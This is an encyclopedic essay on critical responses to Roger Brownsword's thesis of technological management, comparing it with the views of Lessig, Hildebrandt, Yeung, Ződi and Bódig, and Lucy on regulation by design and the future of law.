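# Criticism and reception of Roger Brownsword's technological management thesis

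## Brownsword's thesis and its debt to Lessig

Roger Brownsword is a British legal scholar who holds professorships at King's College London and Bournemouth University. For about two decades he has argued that regulators increasingly control conduct by designing the things and places people use, and that lawyers who study only rules will miss this.

Brownsword (2019), in *Law, Technology and Society*, asked what would follow if measures built into products, processes and places replaced rules in controlling crime and protecting health and the environment. He calls this kind of control technological management. William Lucy's *Law School 2061*, a review of that book and Brownsword's later *Law 3.0*, quotes his definition of it as the use of technologies, typically in designing products or places or in automating processes, "with a view to managing certain kinds of risk". It works by excluding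 either actions, as when a car cannot go faster than the speed limit, or people, as when an automated factory line has no workers who could break a safety rule or be injured because someone else did.

### The golf cart

Brownsword's examples in *The regulatory environment*, a chapter of his 2019 book, include golf carts, and golf clubs as private bodies that use design to protect their property. A club that wants carts kept on the path can post a rule and fine players who drive across the grass. But a player in a hurry may cross anyway, and someone then has to see it, establish who was driving and decide whether the excuse is good enough. The club might next fit the carts with trackers that report straying to the clubhouse. This makes detection more likely, but the club still relies on its rule, and players can still break it. Only the third step, buying carts whose motors cut out at the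 edge of the path, is technological management in the full sense.

In Brownsword's account, the regulator starts with a view about what people should do, here that carts should stay off the grass. The regulator could express that view as a rule, but instead has it built into the cart's design, intending that players will behave as the rule would have required. Players then encounter a fact about what the cart can do. The design still depends on a judgment about right conduct, which the regulator made before the player arrived, and this point matters a good deal to Brownsword's critics.

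The player no longer decides whether to obey, so they earn no credit for staying on the path and cannot leave it for a good reason, such as reaching someone who has collapsed on the fairway. The club stops catching and fining people and concentrates on prevention. Most of the discretion passes to the designer who draws the boundary in the cart's software. The designer decides in advance, for every player, which exceptions to allow, where a club committee used to decide case by case.

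Brownsword studies the cart and the club's rulebook together as parts of the regulatory environment, a concept wider than law that covers everything that channels conduct in a given setting, including legal rules, social norms and design. A modern airport, for example, has rules about smoking and unattended bags, but its building also leads passengers along a single track from check-in through security to the gate, and anyone who wants to board has to follow it in practice. Brownsword (2019), in *Law Disrupted, Law Re-Imagined, Law Re-Invented*, proposed mapping such settings by asking whether a measure is a rule or a technology, whether its source is public or private, whether it is soft or hard, and whether it acts on people from outside or from within. An alarm that sounds when a shopper carries unpaid goods past the exit is a soft technology because it supports a rule, whereas a hard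 technology would keep the exit doors shut. The immobilised cart is a private, hard and external measure.

Brownsword uses this map to trace a shift from "ought" to "can". He calls a measure normative if it tells people what they ought to do but leaves them able to do otherwise, and non-normative if it determines what they can do. He divides normative measures into moral and prudential appeals. A notice asking players to spare the greenkeeper's work is moral, and a notice announcing a fine is prudential. Both try to influence the player's decision, whereas the cut-out motor works whatever the player decides.

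### Gatwick and the three mindsets

London Gatwick airport closed for two days shortly before Christmas 2018 after a reported drone sighting near the airfield. Lucy notes that no footage exists and that some people doubt there was a drone. Brownsword uses the public reaction to distinguish three numbered ways of thinking about law.

In Law 1.0, lawyers try to apply their existing principles and categories consistently. Rules in force at the time already prohibited drones within set zones around airfields, so a lawyer who thinks this way asks how those rules apply to the flight. Brownsword calls this outlook coherentism and regards it as the natural language of judges and litigators. His recurring example is Frank Easterbrook, the American judge who argued in 1996 that a separate law of cyberspace made no more sense than a "law of the horse", since general principles were enough.

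With Law 2.0 the question becomes whether the rules work. The British Airline Pilots' Association complained that the exclusion zones were too small and inadequately enforced. The government agreed that the rules were not fit for purpose, promised the police new powers and extended the no-fly zone to three miles. Legislators and policy-makers think this way, caring more about results than about whether doctrine is coherent.

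Others at Gatwick asked for a technical fix, preferably one that made it impossible to fly a drone near an airport, or otherwise a way to bring drones down. By May 2019 National Air Traffic Services, the public-private body that manages British airspace, claimed that most modern high-end drones had such a geographical limit in their software. Looking for a technical fix of this kind is Law 3.0 thinking. As Lucy explains, design is appealing because it promises to remove two weaknesses of rules. Rules are lax, because they leave room to disobey, and indirect, because they can prevent harm only by influencing the reasoning of the person who might cause it.

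On Lucy's account, Law 3.0 includes both rules revised to serve their purpose and technologies that may "supplement or supplant" them. The British government pursued both after Gatwick, widening the zone while the Home Office reportedly tested counter-drone equipment. Döker (2025) points out in *Roger Brownsword (2024) The Future of Governance*, a review of Brownsword's recent introduction to law, that the numbering borrows from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. In the book under review, Brownsword concedes to critics that Law 3.0 is a conceptual "box" like its predecessors.

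The same caution applies to Brownsword's best-known forecast. *In the year 2061* (Brownsword, 2015) predicted that by that year technological management would be a significant instrument of regulation, but would "co-exist with legal, moral and social norms". Regulators would adopt it sometimes to control crime and sometimes for health, safety or the environment. The article's subtitle, "From law to technological management", invites a stronger reading, as does the remark in the 2019 book that technological management has the ambition of replacing rules. But that remark concerns one measure in one place. The cart's motor makes the club's rule about the path redundant, while the rest of the rulebook and the law of negligence still apply. Lucy finds a bolder expectation in the books, that technological management will keep increasing and regulators will soon stop exhorting drivers to obey speed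 limits because cars will be unable to break them. Even this is a claim about how the mix of law and technological management will change, and it sets no date for the end of law.

### What Lessig had already said

The American legal scholar Lawrence Lessig had made much of this familiar in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999), as Brownsword repeatedly acknowledges in his footnotes. In the revised edition, *Code version 2.0*, Lessig (2006) describes four constraints on a person: law, social norms, the market and architecture. Law constrains through the threat of punishment, norms through stigma, markets through price and architecture through physical burdens. A locked door, in Lessig's example, keeps people out without a command backed by a threat. Software and hardware, which he calls code, are the architecture of cyberspace and regulate in the same way, by determining "what people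 can and cannot do", a phrase that already contains Brownsword's "can".

One constraint can often replace another. Lessig observes that a legislature could try to stop the theft of car radios by threatening thieves with life imprisonment, or manufacturers could make radios that work in only one car. The second option is cheaper and far less barbaric. Governments can also act on people indirectly, by using law to change prices, norms or designs.

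Brownsword also takes the contrast between East Coast and West Coast from Lessig, but he changes its meaning. For Lessig, East Coast Code is the law that Congress enacts in Washington, and West Coast Code is the software that programmers write in Silicon Valley and Redmond. He is interested in how the two interact, especially in how legislators gain power over software once most of it is produced by companies, which governments can pressure.

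Brownsword turned the East Coast and West Coast labels into two models of a whole society, first in 2005 and again in a sequel. In *Neither East Nor West, Is Mid-West Best?*, Brownsword (2006) describes an East Coast whose regulators use legal commands, peer pressure and market adjustments, much as real regulators do, and a West Coast, which he presents as a thought experiment, whose regulators use only technological design. The East Coast model therefore combines three of Lessig's four constraints, while the West Coast model uses only the fourth, architecture. This grouping makes sense only if what matters is whether people can still choose not to comply, as they can when they face a fine, disapproval or a high price.

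### What Brownsword adds

Lessig had applied the argument outside cyberspace before Brownsword did. *Code version 2.0* discusses speed bumps, the wide boulevards with which Napoleon III made Paris harder to barricade, and the decision to place Germany's constitutional court in Karlsruhe, far from the politicians. It also lists four ways to get people to wear seat belts. One is an ignition lock that stops a car from starting until the driver fastens the seat belt, which Brownsword also discusses. American officials estimated that the device would save 7,000 lives a year and prevent 340,000 injuries, but it failed politically because many in the Congress of 1974 saw the private car as a space the state should stay out of.

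Brownsword extends Lessig's account mainly by treating the physical world as a subject in itself, whereas the physical examples in Lessig's book mostly serve to explain how software regulates. He adds biotechnology, neurotechnology and nanotechnology to the regulator's tools, which raises the possibility of altering people as well as their surroundings. He also adds automation that removes people from an activity altogether, which Lessig's picture of a constrained individual does not easily cover. His idea of who regulates has also widened. The 2005 article limited the term to governmental bodies, which excluded a golf club, for example, but by 2019 he was treating private parties who deploy such measures as regulators.

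His second addition concerns practical reason, which is working out what to do and why. In a note to *Code, control, and choice* (2005), Brownsword proposed that "regulation" should mean any channelling of conduct that engages practical reason, and "code" any channelling that bypasses it. He reserved "law" for a moral ideal of regulation. The distinction between regulation and code again rests on an observation by Lessig, quoted in the 2006 sequel, that people comply with code "because one can do nothing else".

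Brownsword's use of the observation was new, or nearly so. He recorded in a last footnote that Lee Tien, an American writing about information technology, had independently reached very similar reservations. Brownsword removed every worry about bad or self-serving regulators by stipulating that the West Coast regulators always mean well, and even that they design in whatever moral code the person choosing between the coasts prefers. He still could not bring himself to choose the West Coast. He argued in the sequel that citizens on the East Coast have two chances to shape the moral character of their community, by having a say in the rules and by deciding to follow them, and that the West Coast denies them both. He admitted that this preference was hard to defend to the victims of violence, and he considered a compromise under which regulators would design out only the gravest threats to people's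 basic interests. Driving a cart on the grass would be far too minor to qualify. But he reached no firm conclusion, and the 2006 article leaves the choice as puzzling as before.

Lessig and Brownsword differ in what they worry about most. Much of Lessig's concern is with concealed regulation. He recounts that after the Supreme Court struck down racially restrictive property covenants in 1948, local governments kept neighbourhoods segregated with railway tracks and with highways that had no easy crossings, and residents took the result for private choice. He does not raise this objection to speed bumps, because people recognise them as deliberate. If the golf club published everything about its carts, including the boundary, the reasons for it and the programmer's name, it would answer Lessig's objection to hidden regulation. Brownsword's objection to the loss of moral choice would remain,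 since the player would still have nothing to decide. The difference is one of emphasis, because Lessig also worries about what very efficient regulation may do to other values, but it affects how far publicity can serve as a remedy.

The third addition comes from *The Future of Governance* (2024), where, as Döker reports, Brownsword objects that Lessig's slogan "code is law" puts law at the top and then raises code to the same level by analogy. He would class both as forms of governance. Law governs through explicit rules that people are expected to follow, code governs through the systems they use, and neither is the standard for the other. In *Five conversations and new directions for law and technology*, Brownsword (2025) concludes that lawyers need not "agonise" over whether code is law and can study it as a different kind of governance project.

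This criticism of Lessig is only half fair. It fits his slogan better than his theory, which already treated law as one of four constraints. Lessig also had a purpose in calling code law. If programmers make a kind of law, citizens may ask who authorised them and which public values they have to respect, and an engineering decision becomes a political one. Brownsword loses that argument when he drops the analogy, and has to find limits on design elsewhere, chiefly in what he calls the commons, the conditions that human existence and agency presuppose. The two also differ in substance over law's rank. For Lessig, law also directs the other constraints, and Brownsword's own 2005 notes quote Lessig's description of it as a "meta-regulator". The 2024 scheme does not give law that seniority by definition.

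Brownsword's account of how design controls people largely restates Lessig's, with a wider range of technologies. He departs from Lessig on the value of being able to disobey and on the standing of law among other forms of governance. His critics focus on these departures, disputing whether control by design is itself a kind of norm, whether it will replace law, and whether the commons and a reworked rule of law can limit it.

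## Hildebrandt and Yeung on regulating people by design

Brownsword holds that a golfer whose cart stops at the edge of the path is constrained by a fact and no longer by a norm. Mireille Hildebrandt, a legal theorist at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, thinks a norm is still at work, though of a different kind from a legal one. Karen Yeung, who holds posts in law and computer science at the University of Birmingham, is less interested in whether to call it a norm and treats design as one of the instruments regulators can choose. The three are colleagues. Brownsword and Yeung edited *Regulating Technologies* (2008), to which Hildebrandt contributed a chapter, and, with Eloise Scotford, *The Oxford Handbook of Law, Regulation, and Technology* (2017).

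### Technological normativity

In *Legal and Technological Normativity*, Hildebrandt (2008) looked for a concept of a norm wide enough to cover both statutes and machines. She defines technological normativity as the effect a technology has in practice on what people do, whether it only encourages or discourages some conduct or compels or prevents it. The definition is descriptive, so calling a device normative does not imply that its effect is good or bad. The definition also ignores the designer's intentions, because nobody planned many of the effects that devices have on daily life.

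One of her examples is the Berlin key, which comes from the French sociologist Bruno Latour. A resident has to push the key through the keyhole to the other side of the door, and once indoors can close the door only by turning the key, which locks it. A landlord's notice asking residents to lock the door would have the same aim, but residents could ignore it.

Hildebrandt borrows a distinction from the philosopher John Searle to separate devices that steer people from devices that compel them. A regulative rule governs something people can do anyway, so a driver who breaks the speed limit is still driving. A constitutive rule defines what counts as doing the thing at all, so where the law requires couples to register a marriage, a couple who fail to register are not married. She applies the distinction to an energy-saving house. The technology is regulative if displays show the occupants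 how much power they use while cooking or showering, because they can choose whether to change their habits. It is constitutive if the house blocks the washing machine for the rest of the day once consumption passes a threshold, because the occupants then have to wash by hand or wait.

The parallel with marriage is imperfect, because registration creates a status that would not exist without the rule, whereas the house takes away something the occupants could do before. But in both cases non-compliance has no effect, since a couple who don't register are not married and occupants who attempt a prohibited load of washing can't run it. The comparison also shows a limit of written law. Law can create the competence to drive and annul it, but a driver who has lost it can still start the car. A fatigue detector connected to the motor can stop a tired driver from going on.

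Hildebrandt's argument is strongest when a device has effects that nobody chose. Suppose the fatigue detector misreads the faces of people with drooping eyelids and keeps stopping their cars. These people cannot drive, although no legislator or engineer decided to bar them. Brownsword's concept of technological management does not cover this exclusion, because it starts from a regulator's view about what people should do, and here there is none. Hildebrandt's definition does cover it, and she argues that if legal norms need democratic legitimacy, so do technologies with a comparable effect on conduct. Lessig could make a similar argument by calling code law, though Hildebrandt complains that he had no answer to the democratic deficit created when governments use technology in place of legislation.

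Brownsword does not accept a second kind of normativity. *In the year 2061* treats the signal that a regulator sends by designing out a choice as no longer normative. The best argument for this is that a norm gives people a reason to act, which they can weigh, follow or defy, and others can then praise or blame them for what they do. Nobody can follow or defy a blocked washing machine. If it counts as a norm because it constrains people, so does a garden wall, and the word no longer distinguishes a notice to keep out from a wall too high to climb.

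Hildebrandt's and Brownsword's positions are closer than their vocabulary suggests. In *Legal Protection by Design*, Hildebrandt cites Brownsword for the point that our notion of law assumes people can disobey it, and she classes a supposed law that nobody can disobey as "discipline or administration". Both would therefore deny that the blocked washing machine is law. Brownsword uses the word "norm" only for what addresses a person's reasons, while Hildebrandt extends it to whatever shapes conduct.

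They also differ about how far to resist such devices. Brownsword and Lee Tien both worried that the devices would take away people's choices. Hildebrandt replied that anyone who wants to reject the technology altogether assumes that engineers can build it in only one way. Engineers could, for instance, make the accelerator harder to push above the speed limit, so that a driver with an emergency could still speed by pushing harder.

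### Legal protection by design

Hildebrandt's main proposal, legal protection by design, builds on this freedom to design things differently. It means building the protections of fundamental rights and the rule of law into the technical systems people depend on. She argues that modern law grew up with writing and print, and because texts are ambiguous, people can dispute what they mean. Courts settle these disputes, and citizens can use them to challenge the state itself. Software needs unambiguous instructions, and most users cannot find out what rules a system applies to them. Digital systems will therefore lack the room for argument that came with printed law unless it is deliberately built in.

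"Legal by design" is almost the opposite of legal protection by design, despite the similar name. Its supporters translate legal rules into code so that compliance is automatic, as in a smart contract, a program that carries out an agreement by itself. Hildebrandt objects that this merges making a rule, applying it and judging disputes about it. Techno-regulation is a broader term for the regulatory effects of technology, including those with no legal basis, whether intended or not. Hildebrandt (2017) argues in *Saved by Design?* that the purpose of legal protection by design is to keep the choice architecture (the way systems arrange people's options) democratically legitimate and open to challenge, rather than to enforce compliance.

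Hildebrandt considers contestability central because someone has to decide whether a legal norm applies to a case, and the person affected may have a good argument that it does not. That person also needs evidence, so she makes testability a precondition. Developers might therefore have to publish source code or keep logs. She counts Article 25 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which requires data protection by design and by default, as an instance of her idea. She also cites the draft EU AI Act's provisions on human oversight and record-keeping.

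Her energy-saving house illustrates this. Suppose a legislature caps household consumption but exempts families caring for a sick person, and suppliers enforce the cap through the meter. A family washing sheets for an incontinent grandfather reaches the cap by noon. In a legal-by-design version, the meter compares the reading with the cap and locks the washing machine. It has no information about the grandfather, and if the programmer left out the exemption, the family has lost it in practice.

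Under legal protection by design, the supplier would have to provide an accurate meter and let the family see the readings, the threshold and any profile it had drawn up of the household. They could then dispute a reading or claim the exemption before someone with the authority to lift the block, and eventually before a court. The supplier might also have to fit an override, so that the family could wash the sheets and justify it later.

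Without the override, the family can contest the block but cannot disobey it, so Brownsword's complaint fully applies for that afternoon. A right to contest protects people against a mistaken or illegitimate rule, but it does not let them decide whether to comply with a sound one. Hildebrandt asks for "resistability" as well as contestability, but most of the measures she lists, such as logs and open-source code, help people challenge a decision after the system has made it.

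In a 2011 article, Hildebrandt responds to the objection that her proposal, which she also calls Ambient Law, is techno-regulation under another name. She argues that law already has a technological form, in writing and print, and that effective protection now has to be recreated in digital infrastructure. For the same reason, she rejects the objections that law should be technologically neutral and that she was proposing top-down command. On neutrality, she argues elsewhere that a law aimed at one technology may be needed to stop that technology from eroding an existing right.

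This answer shows that printed law is no more natural than coded law, but not that built-in protection avoids compulsion. If engineers make a meter that cannot send the family's data to an advertiser, the supplier loses a choice just as the golfer does. Her own example offers a better answer, because Article 25 is an ordinary legal duty on the organisations that process data. They can breach it and dispute its meaning in court. Those who control the system therefore still face a rule in Brownsword's sense, and the people who live with it gain a way to challenge them.

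### Yeung's wider category

Yeung's chapter *Towards an Understanding of Regulation by Design* (2008) appeared in the first of the books she edited with Brownsword. She treats design as an instrument for carrying out regulatory goals and asks, as she would of any other instrument, whether it works and whether its use is legitimate. Regulation by design includes speed limiters, which make speeding impossible, but also speed bumps, which encourage drivers to slow down, and air bags, which reduce injuries in a crash.

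The legal scholar Julia Black's influential definition describes regulation as a sustained and focused attempt to alter the behaviour of others. Yeung objected that some designs achieve the regulator's purpose without changing anyone's behaviour. An air bag protects a driver who drives no better than before, and adding vitamins to flour prevents illness in people who go on eating the same bread. She argued that the definition should be refined to include such designs. *Algorithmic regulation* (Ulbricht and Yeung, 2021) restates her later definition, which accordingly covers intentional attempts to "manage risk or alter behavior".

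Fortified flour, like technological management, is meant to manage risk, but it excludes neither actions nor people and so falls outside Brownsword's term. Yeung's category therefore includes designs that neither address anyone's reasons nor block anyone's conduct, so the question of whether a norm remains hardly arises. Such designs can still be objectionable, for instance if nobody consented to the additive, and someone looking only for lost choices could miss this.

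Prifti (2024), in *The theory of 'Regulation By Design'*, criticises theories that reduce design to a regulatory tool. Designers are unelected and typically private actors with their own interests, so design is not interchangeable with legislation. Prifti would instead define regulation as rule-making within social practices such as design and law. The warning against treating design as a neutral tool is fair, but it has limited force against Yeung, who considers legitimacy and accountability when she assesses design.

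Yeung (2018), in *Algorithmic regulation*, turned to systems that continually collect data from the setting they regulate, compute knowledge from it and use that knowledge to manage risk or alter behaviour. Such a system sets a standard, monitors conduct and intervenes to bring it into line. The golf cart is a very simple example, in which the boundary is fixed, a satellite tracks the cart's position and the motor cuts out if the cart crosses the boundary. In a more sophisticated version, software might redraw the boundary every hour according to how wet the ground was.

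The system may also only make recommendations, a case Yeung (2016) had already examined in *‘Hypernudge’*. A nudge presents options in a way that predictably shifts people's choices without forbidding any option. *Hypernudge* deals with systems that find correlations in large data sets and use them to steer each person's attention in the direction the designer prefers. A clubhouse screen that always ranked the path first among routes across the course would be a crude version.

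These systems raise a difficulty for Brownsword that the immobilised cart does not. Immobilising the cart removes both the player's option and the appeal to the player's reason. A hypernudge leaves every option open but may work because the person never thinks about it. It is not technological management, because it makes no action impossible, but it is hardly a moral or prudential appeal either.

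Impossibility is also a matter of degree. Ulbricht and Yeung discuss research by Eyert, Irgmaier and Ulbricht on the app Uber uses to manage its drivers. The company emphasises the drivers' autonomy, but close measurement and the constant threat of exclusion from the platform make non-compliance almost impossible in practice. Ulbricht and Yeung also describe a study of security systems that flag air passengers for further scrutiny by officials, which is more than advice but less than an automatic penalty.

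Applied to particular designs, the four terms give different results.

| Design | Technological management | Technological normativity | Regulation by design | Algorithmic regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart that cuts out at the edge of the path | Yes | Yes, constitutive | Yes | Yes, in a very simple form |
| Display of household energy use | No | Yes, regulative | Yes | No, if it only informs |
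| Personalised ranking meant to steer choices | No | Yes, regulative | Yes | Yes |
| Vitamins added to flour | No | Doubtful, since conduct need not change | Yes | No |
| Accidental exclusion by a faulty fatigue detector | No | Yes, constitutive | No, since nobody intended it | No, since nobody intended it |

Only Hildebrandt's term covers the accidental exclusion, because Yeung requires a purpose, while only Yeung's "regulation by design" clearly covers the flour.

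### A norm for somebody else

In *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?* (*Cambridge Law Journal*, 2025), Zsolt Ződi and Mátyás Bódig argue that design remains normative for some people. They start from a position close to Brownsword's, that a norm conveys what some people expect of others and guides those others only while non-compliance remains a practicable option. They accept that a device which removes that option "switches off normative guidance" for the person using it.

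They then turn to the other people involved. Legal rules regularly affect one group through another. For example, a law that makes children attend school also limits what their parents can do. Regulators who control people by design use this indirect effect deliberately. The people who own the technology, program it or profit from it can all still act otherwise. By directing a few of them, a regulator can constrain many users.

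In the golf cart example, the old rule guided the players, while the new arrangement guides the people responsible for the settings. A club committee has to decide where the boundary runs, the supplier has to program it as agreed, and the staff have to update it when the course changes. Any of them can fail in these duties, and others can hold them to account. Ződi and Bódig conclude that every regulatory environment is normative for some people and non-normative for others. They write that calling technological management non-normative without qualification is "misleading at best".

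The same reasoning leads Ződi and Bódig to reject Hildebrandt's separate "technological" normativity. She can speak of technological norms that nobody issued only because she sets the designer's intentions aside. They find this unwarranted, since those intentions can matter legally and designers have duties of their own. They accept that some norms have no author, such as the duty not to cause unnecessary suffering. But they see control by design as the work of identifiable people, often acting under state law, and think a second kind of normativity only confuses matters.

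Their approach leaves out the rule that the faulty fatigue detector enforces on the road, that people with drooping eyelids may not keep driving. They could say that the manufacturer broke a duty of care, but the rule itself conveys nobody's expectation, so on their account it is only a side effect. Hildebrandt's term at least describes the constraint those drivers face.

The argument is weaker against Brownsword than its wording suggests. He never claimed that norms disappear from the whole arrangement, since his regulator begins with a view about right conduct. Ződi and Bódig cite passages from 2005 and 2015 in which he notices the shift towards designers and regulators. When he calls the cart non-normative, he is describing its effect on the player, and they agree with him about that effect. Their objection shows only that he should have specified to whom the label "non-normative" applies.

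The correction still has practical value. The cart transfers norms from several hundred club members to the handful of people who set the boundary, whereas "from ought to can" sounds like a loss of norms across society. Anyone who wants to challenge the boundary therefore knows whom to question. But a duty on the programmer does not address Brownsword's complaint that the players can no longer make their own decision about the path.

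The claim that design is always normative for someone is also easier to defend in some settings than in others. If a state requires manufacturers to fit speed limiters, the manufacturers face a norm. Prifti points out that the immediate target of regulation by design may even be a machine, as when code limits what a robot does. In that case, the people behind the machine are the only ones a norm could guide. A private golf club that draws its boundary wherever it likes is a harder case. The club has power over its players, but that power is not a norm that guides the club. Such a norm would have to come from the club's constitution or the law of negligence, and these may leave the position of the boundary entirely to its discretion.

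Ződi and Bódig accept that their concepts would fail if no person were responsible for how a system affected others. Lucy has suggested that this could happen through what Hildebrandt calls data-driven agency, in which systems without minds act on their own predictions and the designer plays a smaller role. Ződi and Bódig reply that this is hypothetical at best. If it did happen, the norm in their account would have nobody left to guide, but Hildebrandt's definition would still apply because it does not depend on a designer's intention.

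## Whether technological management will replace law

Brownsword forecast that technological management would work alongside law in 2061, the centenary of *The Concept of Law*, H.L.A. Hart's classic account of law as a system of rules. He suggested that Hart's account might be redundant by then. In *The Death of Law: Another Obituary* (2022), William Lucy, a legal theorist at Durham University, predicted that law itself would die before 2061. He expects Hart's account to lose its use at least two decades before the centenary, by about 2041.

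### What Lucy expects to die

Lucy uses "law" to mean regulation by rules combined with a particular way of judging people, which he calls law's abstract judgment. The law presumes that everyone subject to it has the same basic capacity to follow rules and the same formal rights. It judges them all by the same general standards and accepts few excuses. An English driver who causes a crash cannot escape liability by pleading flu, a bad night's sleep and a divorce, because the court asks only whether the driving was reasonably competent. In feudal England, by contrast, people's rights and duties depended on a status, such as knight, serf or cleric, that birth usually fixed for life. Lucy therefore sees modern law's disregard for most facts about a person as a form of equality.

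The forecast is therefore narrower than the article's title. A legislature could keep passing statutes, such as one ordering manufacturers to fit speed limiters, long after law in Lucy's sense had stopped governing drivers.

The golf cart example shows what would be lost if technological management replaced law. The club's old rule applied to every player on the assumption that each could understand and follow it, and the committee could accept or reject excuses. When the cart simply stops at the edge of the path, every player is still treated alike, but nobody considers excuses. The club could also program a different boundary for each player based on past behaviour, and the restriction would then no longer be general. Lucy argues that a technological manager has no attachment to general standards and will use them only where they are convenient.

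### The decline of the civil trial

Lucy gives two causes for the coming death of law. The first is that many lawyers, insurers and politicians in common law countries have treated litigation as a disease for at least fifty years. They praise the rule of law but regard lawsuits as slow, expensive and damaging to social ties. In the early 2000s, English courts created a duty to try mediation before trial and could deny costs to a winning party who had refused, although they later accepted reasonable grounds for refusing. British ministries also wanted litigants to bear the full cost of the courts. For Lucy, the complete cure for this supposed disease is law without litigation, which technological management promises by, for example, making contracts impossible to breach, so that nobody can sue over a breach.

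He supports this diagnosis with court statistics from several countries.

| Courts | What the figures count | Change |
|---|---|---|
| US federal courts | Share of civil cases resolved at trial | 15.2% in 1940, 1.8% in 2002 |
| Ontario | Civil trials a year | About 5,000 in the mid-1970s, just over 1,000 in 2003 |
| New South Wales | Civil cases filed | Just under 20,000 in 1991, less than half that in 2009 |
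| Queen's Bench Division, England and Wales | Proceedings issued | Down 24% between 2006 and 2011 |

The last two rows count cases started, not trials, and Lucy merely expects English trials to have fallen similarly. The figures are weak evidence about control by design. The American series ends in 2002, before smart contracts or cars that enforce the speed limit could have kept many disputes out of court. Lucy mentions other causes of the decline in trials, including judges who steer cases towards settlement and, according to the legal historian John Langbein, the American procedural rules of 1938, which strengthened the exchange of evidence before trial.

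The share of American cases that reach trial would be a poor test of whether technological management is replacing law. If design prevented wrongs, people would file fewer cases, but there is no obvious reason why a smaller share of those cases would reach trial. A better test would compare filings in areas where design has replaced a rule and in areas where it has not, but Lucy does not provide that comparison.

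Lucy uses the figures on declining trials mainly as evidence of prevailing attitudes. He thinks a society that valued trials would hardly have let them dwindle unnoticed, and he finds it telling that officials in many places spoke of a crisis while pressure on the civil courts was falling. But people can dislike trials without disliking rules. Lucy accepts that law can exist without courts, and he imagines communities that settle legal disputes by voting, by lottery or by singing contest. Abstract judgment can also survive in a system that holds very few trials, since the two sides in an insurance settlement still bargain over what a court would probably award under the general standard of care.

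### Foucault and the direction of government

Lucy's other cause is broader, and he treats hostility to litigation as one manifestation of it. He takes it from the French philosopher Michel Foucault, who distinguished three overlapping forms of power. Sovereign power is the ruler's right to kill or let live. Biopower disciplines bodies and manages populations, including their birth rates and diseases. Governmentality, the widest of the three, covers the many ways states, firms, families and individuals direct conduct, including their own.

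A government that thinks of its people as a population treats road deaths as a rate to reduce. Lucy argues that policy-makers now see litigation in the same way. Foucault wrote that a power in charge of life needs continuous mechanisms of regulation and correction, and technological management builds such mechanisms into cars, buildings and software.

Foucault thought this kind of power works only on free subjects, who can resist it, but the golfer cannot resist a motor that has cut out. Lucy answers that Foucault's description held as long as rulers had to work through people's choices, and that technology now gives them an alternative. Ződi and Bódig object that such adjustments risk bypassing Foucault's main insights.

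The theory of governmentality also leaves a gap in Lucy's argument. It may explain why a government wants fewer road deaths, but speed cameras and fines are also forms of continuous correction, and they leave drivers free to disobey. To conclude that law will die, Lucy has to assume that regulators will choose whatever works best and that design nearly always works best. The American ignition lock, which failed in Congress despite its expected benefits, is a counterexample.

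### Objections to Law 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0

Lucy had already criticised Brownsword's account of legal change in *Law School 2061*, voicing the objections through imaginary legal historians looking back from that year. Brownsword describes a gradual movement through his three mindsets, whereas Lucy's historians see a single clean break between Law 1.0 and a "regulatory paradigm" that was fully formed by the late 1970s. Within that paradigm, whatever people perceive as a problem is a problem, whatever works is a solution, and the regulator resembles a mechanic repairing a car. A better rule and a cut-out motor are then two tools for the same job, so the step from Law 2.0 to Law 3.0 matters much less.

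In a largely favourable review, *Roger Brownsword (2020) Law 3.0*, Downey (2021) also questions how new the last step is. Engineers were already putting concrete barriers between road lanes in the twentieth century to make head-on collisions impossible. Downey thinks Brownsword should have stressed this continuity, partly because it would reassure lawyers who fear technology.

The historians also doubt the step from Law 1.0 to Law 2.0. In 1751 four select committees had to inspect the many English statutes on trade, highways, felonies and the poor. Legislators had pursued one aim after another without considering how the results fitted together, and critics complained that the statutes were incoherent. People were therefore making law to serve policy, and worrying about the effect on its coherence, at least as early as the eighteenth century. The objection applies to Brownsword because he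 still writes in *Five conversations* that the first wave of technological disruption led lawyers to ask "for the first time" whether their rules were fit for purpose. He could reply that the three mindsets coexist, which is how Downey understands them. That would save the classification but weaken his account of one mindset disrupting another.

The same example counts against Lucy's claim of a clean break. If Parliament was already legislating to fix problems with highways and poverty, the regulatory paradigm did not begin in the twentieth century. Lucy could reply that the new element is the regulator's indifference between rules and other tools, but that would put the important break between Law 2.0 and Law 3.0, where Brownsword's account already has one.

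Ződi and Bódig object to separating coherence from policy in the law of any period. Contract law, for example, can be described both as a policy for encouraging trade and as a set of principles about promises, and lawyers need both descriptions. Ződi and Bódig complain that Brownsword assigns coherence to Law 1.0 and policy to the later mindsets, then has to reintroduce coherence in Law 3.0 as a "new coherentism".

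Brownsword has a partial defence. In a passage Lucy quotes, he asks that regulation cohere with the full range of regulators' responsibilities, and he applies this test to every mode of regulation, public or private. A golf club with a consistent rulebook could still fail it because of a badly designed cart. This differs from the older demand that legal doctrines fit together. But he thereby concedes that policymakers need coherence too, so Law 1.0 and Law 2.0 are better understood as differing in emphasis. Brownsword cites Michael Guihot's *Coherence in Technology Law* (2019) on a separate question, whether scholarship on law and technology forms a coherent field.

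### The value and inventiveness of Law 1.0

Finally, Lucy complains that Brownsword undervalues Law 1.0. In his imagined future, governments produce so many statutes that lawyers need artificial intelligence to know the law. The governments then try software that issues each citizen personal legal directives. The directives prove unreliable, and protesters call the arrangement "Feudalism 2.0" because it again gives different people different rules. Some countries respond by simplifying their law and asking whether each new bill is necessary.

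Brownsword acknowledged some of the appeal of Law 1.0 in a short 2020 essay that shares the title *Law 3.0* with his book. He credited Law 1.0 with a residual sense that common law principles are reasonable and legitimate, and called Law 3.0 "extremely instrumental" by comparison. But Lucy's point is about the equality that comes from applying the same rules to everyone, which reasonable principles do not guarantee.

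To illustrate judges' inventiveness, Lucy imagines courts dealing with crashes by self-driving cars. They begin with an analogy to liability for animals and, over a decade or so, develop a general principle of liability without fault. Courts in other countries follow Brownsword's advice and leave the question to elected regulators, but after two decades of legislative deadlock they borrow the principle. This hypothetical example shows only that judges could develop such a principle. Brownsword maintains that judges typically have "neither the mandate nor the resources" to manage technological transitions. The two positions are partly compatible, since a court can decide who pays after a crash but cannot run a testing programme before the cars are sold.

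This praise of Law 1.0 is hard to reconcile with the obituary that followed. The review imagines three kinds of jurisdiction in 2061: one that has adopted technological management wholeheartedly, one that combines it with law much as Brownsword foresaw, and one that has rejected it and returned to simple rules. Law 1.0 flourishes in the last two. In the obituary, Lucy describes Law 1.0 as dead and makes no exceptions for any jurisdiction.

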